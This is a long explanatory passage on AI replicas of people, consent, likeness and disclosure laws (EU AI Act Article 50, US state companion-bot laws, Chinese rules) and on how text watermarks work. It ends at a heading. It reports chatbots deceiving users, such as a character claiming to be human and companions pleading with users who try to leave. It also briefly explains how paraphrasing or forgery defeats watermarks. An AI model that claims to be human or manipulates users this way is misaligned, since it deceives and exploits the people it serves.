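People may hope to notice when a speaker's face has been altered. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) tested milder alterations in two experiments with 2,000 people. Participants watched six short videos of people telling a true or invented story about someone they knew. Some videos were unaltered. Others used ordinary Microsoft Teams features to smooth the speaker's skin, adjust the lighting and add a virtual background, or to replace the speaker with an animated avatar.

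Participants trusted speakers less when the videos were AI-altered, and were less confident in their own judgements. The drop was clearest in the second experiment, where each person saw both altered and unaltered speakers. This pattern resembles the replicant effect. Yet participants were no worse at telling lies from truth, and no more likely to think that a speaker behind an avatar was lying.

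This makes sense if faces reveal little about honesty. Earlier research found that people spot lies with about 54% accuracy, only slightly better than guessing, so an avatar can't make them much worse at it. The result is reassuring for someone who uses an avatar because she has no camera or wants privacy, though people may trust her less. It offers little protection against impostors, because the avatars were obviously artificial and real people were speaking through them, whereas a good replica of Rubio wouldn't look altered.

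### Who can consent, and to what

A living adult should decide for herself whether anyone may make a replica of her, and her agreement should cover a particular use. Someone who lets researchers simulate her survey answers hasn't agreed to a chatbot that flirts in her voice. She needs to know who will run the replica, who will talk to it, and whether it may give opinions she never expressed.

She also needs a time limit, because the same material becomes more revealing as models improve. On the full set of 177 questions, replicas built from the same interviews by Park and colleagues matched their originals 68.85% of the time with the model used in 2024 and 72.4% with the one used in 2026. The researchers had warned participants that this could happen, restricted the data to academic use and promised to honour withdrawal requests for 25 years. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a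 policy brief by Park, Zou and colleagues (2025), called for consent and monitoring rules for such replicas generally.

A replica built from a person's messages also draws on what other people wrote to her, so her consent doesn't cover everything in it. If it is built from the messages a wife exchanged with her husband over ten years, it also contains much of his private life.

When someone dies, their own instructions about a replica should come first. If there are none, relatives can reasonably decide whether to keep a private replica that repeats what the person said. They have a much weaker claim to let it speak publicly on matters the person never addressed, because even relatives who knew the person well would be guessing. Anyone the replica is meant to talk to should also have to agree, and should be able to stop regardless of what the dead person paid for. A young child can't give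 meaningful consent to a replica of a parent.

### What likeness laws cover

Existing laws mostly protect faces and voices, and often only those with commercial value. In the United States, people rely on state laws, which vary. California requires consent for digital replicas of dead people in films and recordings for 70 years after death, but only if their voice or likeness had commercial value when they died. The law therefore protects a film star's estate but not Carol. California also lets performers escape contracts that grant vague rights to replicate them, if they had no lawyer or union to negotiate for them.

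The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right over their own voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). It would require platforms to take down deepfakes that the person portrayed hadn't licensed, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) explains. A version introduced in 2025 would have limited licences from living adults to ten years and let heirs renew protection for up to 70 years after death. But Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), so Americans still don't have this federal right.

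In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader rule as a change to copyright law. It would forbid publishing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent, until 50 years after the person's death. Satire and parody would be exempt. This comes closer to what ordinary people need than a right based on commercial value. But because the rule concerns publication, it would not cover a replica used privately within a family, even one that keeps contacting the children against their wishes.

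Both proposals also fail to cover written imitation. The American bill protects "voice and visual likeness", according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026), and the Danish one protects physical characteristics. A chatbot that writes like Carol and invents opinions for her uses neither her face nor her voice. Fraud and defamation law may help if the chatbot cheats or defames a living person, and European data protection law limits the use of a living person's messages, but its EU-wide rules don't apply to the dead. Extending likeness rights to writing style would be a mistake, because novelists and parodists imitate style all the time. A narrower rule against presenting generated statements as a real person's own words would address the harm and leave those writers free to imitate style.

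## What disclosure laws require and what they leave out

Disclosure laws protect the audience by requiring someone to tell it that AI is involved, whereas likeness laws protect the person a replica imitates. The broadest disclosure law is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers chatbots, companions, agents, deepfakes and some published text, but it hardly applies to messages that people send in their own names.

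The Act imposes duties on providers and deployers. A provider puts an AI system on the market under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer uses such a system professionally, like a newspaper that has a chatbot summarise council meetings. Either can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, adopted on 20 July 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. But national regulators, who do most of the enforcing, will probably follow the guidelines.

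### When people must learn that they are talking to an AI

A provider must design any system that talks directly with people so that those people learn it is an AI no later than the start of the conversation. A plain notice such as "You are interacting with an AI system" is usually enough. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant", since people can be assistants too.

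Providers can leave out the notice if the user is obviously talking to an AI. The Commission reads this exception very narrowly, requiring that an average member of the likely audience have almost no doubt. A coding tool that only professional developers can use qualifies, and so does a character in a single-player game that no other human can join. A helpdesk chatbot doesn't, because customers may think that a person is replying. Providers can't claim the exception just because everyone has heard of chatbots. They also can't claim it if children or other vulnerable people may use the system and find it less obvious that they are talking to an AI. Character.AI's Oscar Wilde would therefore probably need a notice in the EU, since some users might wonder whether a person was playing him, even if few adults would believe they had reached Wilde himself.

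A single notice is unlikely to be enough for AI companions. The Commission expects periodic reminders when users may become attached or dependent, when they may be in distress, and when a misunderstanding could have serious consequences, as with health or financial advice. It does not specify how often the reminders should appear.

A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks or seems confused about its nature. The Nastia character that told Phillips it was "fully flesh and blood" would break this rule if it gave an EU user the same answer. The guidelines make no exception for characters staying in role, so they are stricter than a rule that applies only to sincere questions. This will disrupt some stories, but providers won't have to guess whether a question is sincere.

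AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for someone, such as booking a hotel or answering email, must identify themselves as AI and also name the person or company they act for. Otherwise the recipient wouldn't know whom to hold to an agreement. Providers often can't predict whom their agents will contact, so they must then instruct the agents to identify themselves whenever the recipient is reasonably likely to be human.

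### Hidden marks and visible labels

Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and make a means of detecting the marks available. The recipient of a marked message sees nothing unusual. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. That grace period has ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers do not have to mark content generated before August.

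Deployers are responsible for visible labels, including those on deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. The Commission includes depictions of people who don't exist but plausibly could, so an AI-generated photograph on an invented commenter's profile probably counts. A chatbot that imitates someone's dead mother only in writing doesn't count, because the definition excludes text. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a disclosure that doesn't interfere with enjoying them.

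AI-written text needs a visible label if a deployer publishes it to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. The deployer can omit the label if a human has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find. If AI substantially reworks the text after the editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies.

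### Where editing ends and rewriting begins

One exception to the marking duty matters a great deal for writing assistants. Providers don't have to mark text if the AI did only "standard editing" or didn't substantially change the user's input or its meaning. The Commission treats spelling and grammar fixes, minor polishing and even translation as exempt, but summaries need a mark.

It is less clear when rewriting needs a mark, because the guidelines give two slightly different tests. They define a material change that affects "meaning, style or intent" as going beyond standard editing, but their list of examples requires a mark for rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning". If Ruth asks a model to make her paragraph about vaccination more formal, and it keeps her argument intact, the new style is enough to require a mark under the definition but not under the example, since her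 meaning is the same. The definition is probably the better guide, because the guidelines use the same three words again for the second half of the exception.

If so, most AI rewrites need a mark. In van Nuenen's tests, models changed people's style considerably even when told to preserve it. The user's request doesn't settle whether a rewrite needs a mark either. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, one grammar edit reversed a student's comparison, which clearly changed the meaning.

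Checking every output for such changes would be expensive, so many providers will presumably mark everything their models write. This would be lawful, but readers couldn't tell from a mark whether the model had corrected three commas or written the whole letter.

The Commission also exempts assistive technology that only transforms a disabled person's own input, such as a synthetic voice for someone who can't speak. The man with dyslexia who spends an evening on a letter to his partner probably can't rely on this exemption, because the chatbot wrote most of the sentences. But the mark is invisible, so he doesn't have to explain his disability to her.

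### Messages that a person sends

If John has ChatGPT draft an apology and texts it to his friend, the EU AI Act doesn't require him to tell her that AI wrote it, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission applies this exemption even to someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The exemption ends when a person regularly earns money from the activity or does it as part of their work. OpenAI must still mark the text of John's apology as AI-generated, whatever he uses it for.

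Most AI-written work messages don't require disclosure, for a different reason. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI applies only when the AI communicates with them directly. If an employee reviews a draft and sends it, the recipient is dealing with the employee, so customer service staff can answer complaints with AI-written text without mentioning it. The label for public-interest text doesn't apply either, because private correspondence, even for work, isn't published.

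It therefore matters what counts as reviewing a message. Under the guidelines, a human must have "properly reviewed" and sent it, and just being able to step in isn't enough. But the Commission spells out what a proper review involves only for publications, not for messages. People often approve AI text unchanged, as most did in Röttger and colleagues' and Huq and colleagues' experiments. A company could give a worker five seconds to review and send each draft and call the result human correspondence. Regulators would have to look at internal records to find out.

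This is probably the largest loophole in Article 50. The exemption for John protects his privacy, but a business that answers thousands of customers has no comparable claim. If its staff really read what they send, the customer is dealing with a responsible person, which is a good reason not to require a notice. If they don't, the customer is in effect talking to a chatbot.

Autocomplete is also exempt from the notice, because the Commission doesn't regard text completion as direct interaction. A notice would add little, since the writer already knows that software is suggesting the words. But she doesn't know whether the suggestions favour one side, and nothing in Article 50 requires the provider to tell her. Nor does it require the provider of a chatbot like the one in Shen and colleagues' experiment to disclose a hidden commercial interest. The chatbot could state in every message that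 it is an AI and still conceal what it is selling.

### Five cases

The table applies Article 50 to five messages or conversations in the EU.

| Case | What the other person must learn | Hidden mark in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| An email with AI-corrected spelling | Nothing | No |
| An apology that a chatbot drafts and John sends | Nothing | Yes |
| An agent that emails a supplier by itself | That it is an AI, and which company it acts for | Yes |
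| A companion | That it is an AI: at the start, periodically, and whenever the user asks | Yes |
| An invented commenter run by a firm | Depends on the subject and on who posts the comments | Yes |

When an AI agent sends the message, the company that supplies the agent must build in the disclosure. Suppose a café uses an agent to order 50 chairs by email. The furniture seller must be told that an AI wrote the email and that it was acting for the café. If the café's manager reads the same draft and sends it herself, the seller need not be told about the AI. That difference is reasonable if she has checked the order, because she is then responsible for the number of chairs. No disclosure is required if only the seller's software will read the email, because there is no person to inform.

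The invented commenter is the most complicated case, though on paper the law handles it well. Say a hospital company creates "Megan", a nurse who defends its safety record on a public local forum. If software posts Megan's replies automatically, it has to identify itself as AI. If an employee reads and posts each reply, that duty no longer applies, but the text still needs a label because hospital safety is a matter of public interest. The company could avoid the label only by checking the facts and publicly accepting editorial responsibility, which would reveal that it invented Megan.

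If a furniture company runs Megan and she praises its armchairs, Article 50 requires no label on her comments as long as an employee reviews and posts them. The company would still be breaking EU consumer law, which forbids a business to pose as a consumer, but not the AI Act.

Even if the Act required an "AI-generated" label, readers wouldn't learn from it what they most need to know, which is that Megan has never worked as a nurse and that the hospital is paying for her opinions. A real nurse who used AI to write her comments would get the same label and look no more honest than Megan. A duty to disclose that a speaker is invented, and who runs her, would help readers more than a label about the software.

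The Zurich experiment would also have been hard to stop with Article 50. The researchers read each comment before posting it, so the accounts arguably weren't AI systems interacting directly with the forum's users. The Act also exempts AI systems that researchers develop solely for scientific research, although it isn't clear that this covers ordinary commercial models used in a study. The labeling requirement for public-interest text might have applied, since nobody publicly took responsibility for the comments.

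### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 50 of the AI Act addresses people not knowing that AI is involved. Article 5 bans some manipulation whether or not people know about the AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The ban, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour.

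A regulator must also show that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, that it leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that this decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Lawyers disagree about whether the company must have intended to manipulate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reads the ban as covering only intentional manipulation and argues that the word "purposefully" implies a very high standard of proof. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate. The second reading fits the text better, because the words "or the effect" would be pointless if only intent mattered. Still, a company whose model learned to guilt-trip users through training on user ratings could argue that nobody used this technique purposefully.

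The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. Even the most effective farewell reply in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment delayed people only briefly, so any serious harm would have to build up over hundreds of conversations. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers a man whom a chatbot may have manipulated into serious harm in this gradual way. Article 5 would seem to ban that chatbot outright. But nobody had brought a criminal or civil case over what happened to him, possibly because evidence of causation or intent was missing.

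Causation is hard to prove for one person even when it is clear for a group. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people would have moved towards a harmful belief anyway, and that a biased chatbot raises the number to 46. It has changed 16 minds, but no one can tell which 16 of the 46 they are, so a court deciding whether to compensate one investor could not tell whether that investor was among them. A regulator has an easier task because the ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely. An experiment like Shen and colleagues' could help to show that likelihood without identifying a victim.

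Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on the list, although it may be the vulnerability that AI companions are best placed to exploit.

A recent addition to Article 5 shows how lawmakers could write a more practical ban. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks this ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. A regulator can test the system without having to prove what the company wanted or what harm a particular victim suffered. The same approach could work for specific tactics, such as pleading with a user who has said goodbye,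 which De Freitas and colleagues found by running a few hundred test chats per app. It wouldn't work for manipulation in general, because unfair arguments are much harder for a regulator to recognise than nude images.

The Commission has started to move in this direction for children. On 17 September 2026 it proposed the KIDS Act. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes the proposal as a shift in focus from what AI tells children to how companies design it. Providers of companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The act would also cover some general-purpose chatbots. Roeingh asks how a provider can test for harm that may appear only over time. A trial like Kirk and colleagues', which measured attachment over four weeks, is one way to test adults,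 but few parents or ethics committees would let a company try to make children dependent on a chatbot to measure that harm.

### Companion laws in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 50, so states have written their own rules, mostly for companion bots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws passed by September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine start in 2027.

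All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Some require this only at the start, others repeatedly. Washington goes furthest, requiring providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling anyone that it is human, while several other states apply this rule only to minors. All twelve also require a procedure for detecting that a user may be suicidal and referring them to help, which Article 50 does not.

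Ten of the twelve laws, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections for minors, such as limits on sexual content, rewards for staying longer and emotional manipulation. Connecticut's law, the strictest in form, forbids offering minors a companion if the provider could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Since a language model can produce almost anything, a cautious company might bar minors entirely.

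California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law stands out because it lets injured users sue the company themselves, so, as Mills notes, litigation doesn't have to wait for a regulator.

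New York then went beyond disclosure. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B, which bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with anyone under 18. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person or that it has emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. It also may not use flattery or encourage secrecy. The law takes effect on 1 January, and the state attorney general can seek damages, the shutdown of the chatbot and the destruction of data.

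New York's law addresses a problem that reminders leave unsolved. A companion that tells a fourteen-year-old "I exist solely for you" would break the law even under a banner identifying it as AI. But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that several categories are vague or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her question is fair, since a homework helper that writes "Great work!" may be flattering a child or just encouraging her, and one that recommends a novel has arguably expressed an opinion.

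The state laws do little about the other cases in the table. John's apology doesn't involve a companion chatbot, and nearly all of the twelve laws exempt chatbots that serve business purposes. For invented commenters, the most relevant American rules are older or more general. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Federal rules against fake reviews cover Megan's praise for the armchairs, but not her views on hospital safety.

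### China's rules

China's labelling measures, which have applied since 1 September 2025, put duties on platforms and ordinary users as well as AI companies. AI services must put visible labels on generated content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tag posts as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it, even if they are posting for fun. The EU would usually exempt someone posting for fun. But the Chinese duty concerns posting online, so it too leaves out a text that John sends only to his friend.

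Platforms will sometimes apply the tag for suspected content to people who wrote every word themselves, and experiments on the replicant effect suggest that readers will then trust those people less.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for "human-like" services that imitate a personality and engage users emotionally. The draft went further than Article 50 in regulating how a companion behaves. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, have a human take over when someone threatens suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. They would also have to make leaving easy and stop the service when a user asks, which would rule out most of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The draft would also bar services from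 simulating an elderly user's relatives. This would protect some people from fraud, but it would also prevent an elderly widower from talking to a replica of his wife, even if they had both agreed to it.

These terms are from a draft, and the final rules may differ. Their effect also depends heavily on the Chinese state, which requires AI services to follow its limits on political speech. The duty to monitor users' emotional state for signs of dependence would require companies to analyse intimate conversations, and Chinese users have little protection if the authorities want to see those conversations.

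### Will people notice the labels?

A common objection is that people stop noticing disclosures that appear everywhere, as they did with cookie banners. The Commission tells providers to fit notices to the context to avoid this "banner blindness". In the German nutrition study, most readers of the labelled text missed the label. Users of AI companions could also stop noticing reminders, or the reminders could merely upset users who already know they are confiding in software.

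Labeling only some messages can also mislead people, because they may infer that a human wrote the rest. Suppose AI writes half of a company's replies to customers, staff approve and send four-fifths of those, and only the remaining fifth carry a notice. Out of every 100 replies, 10 carry a notice, and AI wrote 40 of the other 90. A customer who assumes a human wrote the replies without a notice will be wrong about almost half of them.

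A notice can be worthwhile without changing everyone's behaviour, because it is easy to add and helps people who don't know they are dealing with an AI. An honest answer to a direct question is better, because users get it when they want it and won't learn to ignore it. The objection does count against relying on reminders to prevent dependence, since Jessie's farewell tactics worked even on people who knew Jessie was an AI.

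### Age checks

Laws that protect minors need a way to identify them. Under most American companion laws, the special rules apply only if the provider is aware that someone is under age or has good grounds to think so. This gives companies an incentive not to check ages too closely. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia instead require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, though Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content.

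Estimating age means collecting information about adults as well. A company might ask for identity documents, scan faces or infer age from what people write. That information, combined with years of intimate chats, creates a record that many users would be horrified to see leaked or sold. Teenagers can also get around these checks by borrowing an older sibling's account.

Georgia's compromise is sensible because it requires age checks only for the features that pose the greatest risk. Lawmakers could further reduce the need for checks by giving some protections to everyone. Adults also benefit when a companion discloses that it is an AI and lets them leave, and providers can offer both protections without asking for a birth date.

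### Free speech

In the United States, companies can argue that these laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Courts have generally been lenient toward laws that only require a business to state an uncontroversial fact about its product. "This is an AI" seems to be such a fact, so the basic notices should be fairly safe from such challenges.

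New York's ban is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it restricts what a character may express. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech and that children also have a right to receive it. A company could make the same argument about a chatbot that plays a fictional friend with opinions. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, a federal judge declined in 2025 to hold at that early stage that it does, and the case settled before a higher court could decide.

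New York can best argue that it is regulating a product's design, because a companion, unlike a game sold in a store, responds to one child, remembers what she has told it and may be built to keep her talking. That argument is strong for restricting companions from encouraging secrecy or claiming to be a real person, which could lead a child to act on a falsehood, but weak for restricting the opinions they express. A narrower law would be easier to defend in court and would protect children almost as well.

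The EU faces the question in a different form, because its Charter of Fundamental Rights allows proportionate limits on expression. It defends its new ban on sexual deepfakes as closely tailored because the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. The general ban on manipulation is less clearly defined, which is one reason to keep its threshold of significant harm despite the difficulties the threshold causes.

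### Enforcement

Honest companies will follow these laws, but the people who do the most damage may ignore them. Kovalchuk (2026) points out in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that foreign states behind disinformation are beyond the AI Act's reach. In practice, so is anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose files are public, and runs a modified copy on private computers. Article 50 also applies to open-source AI systems, but not to someone who publishes only a model for others to build on.

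The Act can still make such campaigns less convenient by binding the commercial tools and services that many operators use. In October, for example, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of Russian and Iranian operators. Kovalchuk considers it an open question whether this indirect pressure limits state-backed operations, which can switch to tools that don't comply. This pressure probably deters careless operators and small firms more than intelligence agencies.

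Disclosure laws are also hard to enforce, because regulators can't tell from an email whether an employee read it before sending it, and few recipients would think to complain about a message that seems human. American states have a further problem because President Donald Trump has warned them not to regulate AI, and companies may hope the federal government will override their laws.

Companions are much easier to check. Anyone can open an app, ask a character whether it is human and keep a screenshot of the answer, as Phillips did. In the EU, any person can take the screenshot to a national regulator, and in California an injured user can take it to court.

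## How technical marks can show where a message came from

AI detectors usually classify a text by its style. A watermark is a more definite signal, a pattern that the provider deliberately builds into the model's choice of words. Readers can't see the pattern, but software with the right key can find it. The AI Act's marking duty has turned text watermarks from a research topic into an ordinary feature of commercial models. Other methods instead try to prove that a real person or a known source is behind a message.

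### Hiding a pattern in word choices

After "The weather today was cold and", a model could continue with "grey" or "overcast", and it normally settles such choices at random. Watermarking makes use of them. The best-known published scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time:

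1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key to get a number.
2. It uses that number to split the model's vocabulary, often 50,000 tokens or more, into a "green list" and a "red list". The split looks random to anyone without the key.
3. It slightly raises the model's score for every green token, and the model then picks the next token as usual.
4. The new token leads to a new split, and the process repeats.

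Suppose "grey" is on the green list, "overcast" is on the red list, and the model would otherwise be equally likely to choose either. With the boost the researchers used in their main example, it would choose "grey" about 88% of the time. After "Barack", however, "Obama" is so likely that the model will almost always choose it, even if it is on the red list. The pattern therefore builds up where several wordings would fit, and it rarely changes names or facts.

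A detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It reconstructs the lists, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green tokens, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone who writes without the key will use about γT green tokens. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which measures how much that count usually varies by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as watermarked if z is above 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 human texts in 100,000.

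### Why short messages are hard to mark

A high proportion of green tokens is much less likely to occur by chance in a long text than in a short one. Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and 65% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green. If the text has 40 tokens, 26 are green, compared with the 20 expected by chance, so z is 6 / 3.16, or about 1.9. Three or four in every hundred human texts of that length would score as high. If the text has 200 tokens, 130 are green, compared with the 100 expected by chance, so z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2.

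The score grows with the square root of the text's length, so doubling the score takes four times as much text. If John's apology is 60 words long, or about 80 tokens, it scores only 2.7. A detector that flagged text with such a low score would also flag many apologies that people wrote themselves.

Detection depends on the share of green tokens as well as the message's length. One watermarked example in the original article has only 36 tokens, but 28 are green, compared with the 9 expected by chance, and it scores above 7. A provider could make short messages easier to detect by boosting green tokens more, but this would make the wording more awkward. Apologies also rely on set phrases such as "I'm so sorry", which give the model few chances to favor green tokens.

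### What Claude's watermark reveals

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would watermark the text its Claude models write for users worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 for its Gemini models.

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a small knockout tournament. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, gives an example with three secret lists. The model first draws eight candidates in its usual way. The first list cuts them to four, the second to two, and the third to one. A word the model would rarely use is unlikely to be among the eight.

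According to Anthropic, this approach changes only where the randomness comes from. Claude still chooses "grey" in some sentences and "overcast" in others, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match it. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The players wouldn't notice a difference, but anyone who knew pi could later recognise the sequence.

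A detected watermark means Claude probably helped produce the text. It contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the conversation. A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because another company's model would use a different key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists watermarks for older models as well as new ones, although some older models may not mark text reliably when developers change certain settings.

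### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how companies can meet the marking duty. Independent experts drafted it, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show regulators that their own methods are good enough.

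For images, audio, video and documents, the Code generally requires both an invisible watermark and a signed record in the file. Plain text can't carry such a record, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, doesn't need a watermark either. The marking duty covers John's apology in principle, but the apology is short enough that a company following the Code can leave it unmarked. Ruth's paragraph of about 100 words would also fall below the threshold.

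The drafters have given two reasons for the threshold. The Code says that shorter texts often can't carry a watermark with even basic reliability. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told the news site Euractiv that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Both problems arise because a watermark must change the wording of a short text more strongly to be detectable. The drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Puccetti cites one method that reliably detected marks in as few as 35 tokens, though its success depended heavily on how much the wording could vary.

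Even if a message is marked, the person who receives it may not be able to check the mark. Because text watermarks are less reliable than other marks, the Code lets companies restrict their detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for such organisations and some businesses, so John's friend can't use it.

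An expert who doesn't know which model to suspect may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service.

### Does watermarking make the writing worse?

Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argues that a writing tool should never sacrifice clarity or meaning to embed hidden clues about a text's origin. He particularly objects to Anthropic's claim that its watermark leaves quality unchanged, because the watermark works by influencing word choice.

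Google tested how watermarking affects answer quality on almost 20 million Gemini responses. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that users rated watermarked answers as highly as others. Raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference either. These tests can't rule out that watermarking occasionally leads to a weaker word, because people rarely mark down a whole answer for one word.

A better reply to Gruber is that an unmarked model also chooses between "grey" and "overcast" at random. If the watermark does not change the model's odds, it replaces one arbitrary choice with another, and the result is as likely to be better as worse. His objection is stronger against green lists, which do change the odds. With either kind of watermark, people who care about their exact words have more reason to worry about the changes of style that van Nuenen measured than about the watermark.

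### Editing, forgery and unmarked models

A watermark in a long text usually survives light editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text in which every token is green, and an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens. Each change can also make the next token no longer green, because the lists depend on the previous token. At least 600 green tokens remain, for a score of 6.3. But the 200-token text with 130 green tokens scores barely above the threshold of 4, and losing two green tokens would take it below. Paraphrasing the whole text with an unmarked model would remove most of the pattern from either text.

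A watermark that survives editing also makes forgery easier, which Puccetti describes as a basic conflict. Suppose a chatbot drafts a long apology for John and somebody changes "I was wrong" to "you were wrong". Nearly all the green tokens remain, so a detector would still attribute the whole message to the chatbot, including the accusation. Attackers may also learn a watermark's pattern by querying the model many times, and then imitate it in other texts.

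Open-weight models are harder to mark because the software usually adds the watermark while the model is generating text, and anyone running the model on their own computer can switch that step off. Developers can instead train the model on marked text so that it learns to produce the watermark itself. In one study that Puccetti reviews, marking 5% of the training data was enough for statistical detection. However, the signal tends to be weaker, and further training can remove it.

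A provider could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies when someone submits a text to check. This works better than a watermark when the text has been edited, but the provider would have to store people's love letters and apologies. The Code makes such logging optional and requires limits on how long providers keep the data.

### What a mark says about a mixed message

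Most AI-assisted messages combine a person's words with a model's, and a watermark score doesn't measure how much each contributed. Suppose Ruth writes a 200-token letter in which half the tokens are her own and half come from a model that makes 65% of its tokens green. About half of her tokens are green by chance, so the letter has about 115 green tokens and scores 2.1. A 1,000-token essay with the same mix scores 4.7, which is higher than the 4.2 for a 200-token letter that the model wrote entirely.

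A model that corrects only grammar chooses few words, so Anthropic expects that the watermark will often be undetectable. A translation carries a full watermark because the model chooses every word, even if all the ideas are the original writer's. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

The mark also doesn't show whose views the text expresses. It could be equally strong whether a model reworded Ruth's full argument or invented her reasons from a single number. A model can even reverse a writer's meaning by changing too few words to leave a detectable pattern. Nor does a watermark show whether a message is honest. The invented nurse Megan's comments would carry no watermark if an employee typed them himself, while a real nurse's AI-translated comments would carry one.

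Readers may still treat a mark as proof that AI did all the work. According to Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions after the announcement, and some feared this reaction. A post on The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, predicts "uninformed snap judgments". People who use AI to translate their own words have the most to lose. The Code allows but doesn't require detectors to show how much of a text came from AI and which parts, which would be fairer than a simple yes or no.

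### Signed records of origin

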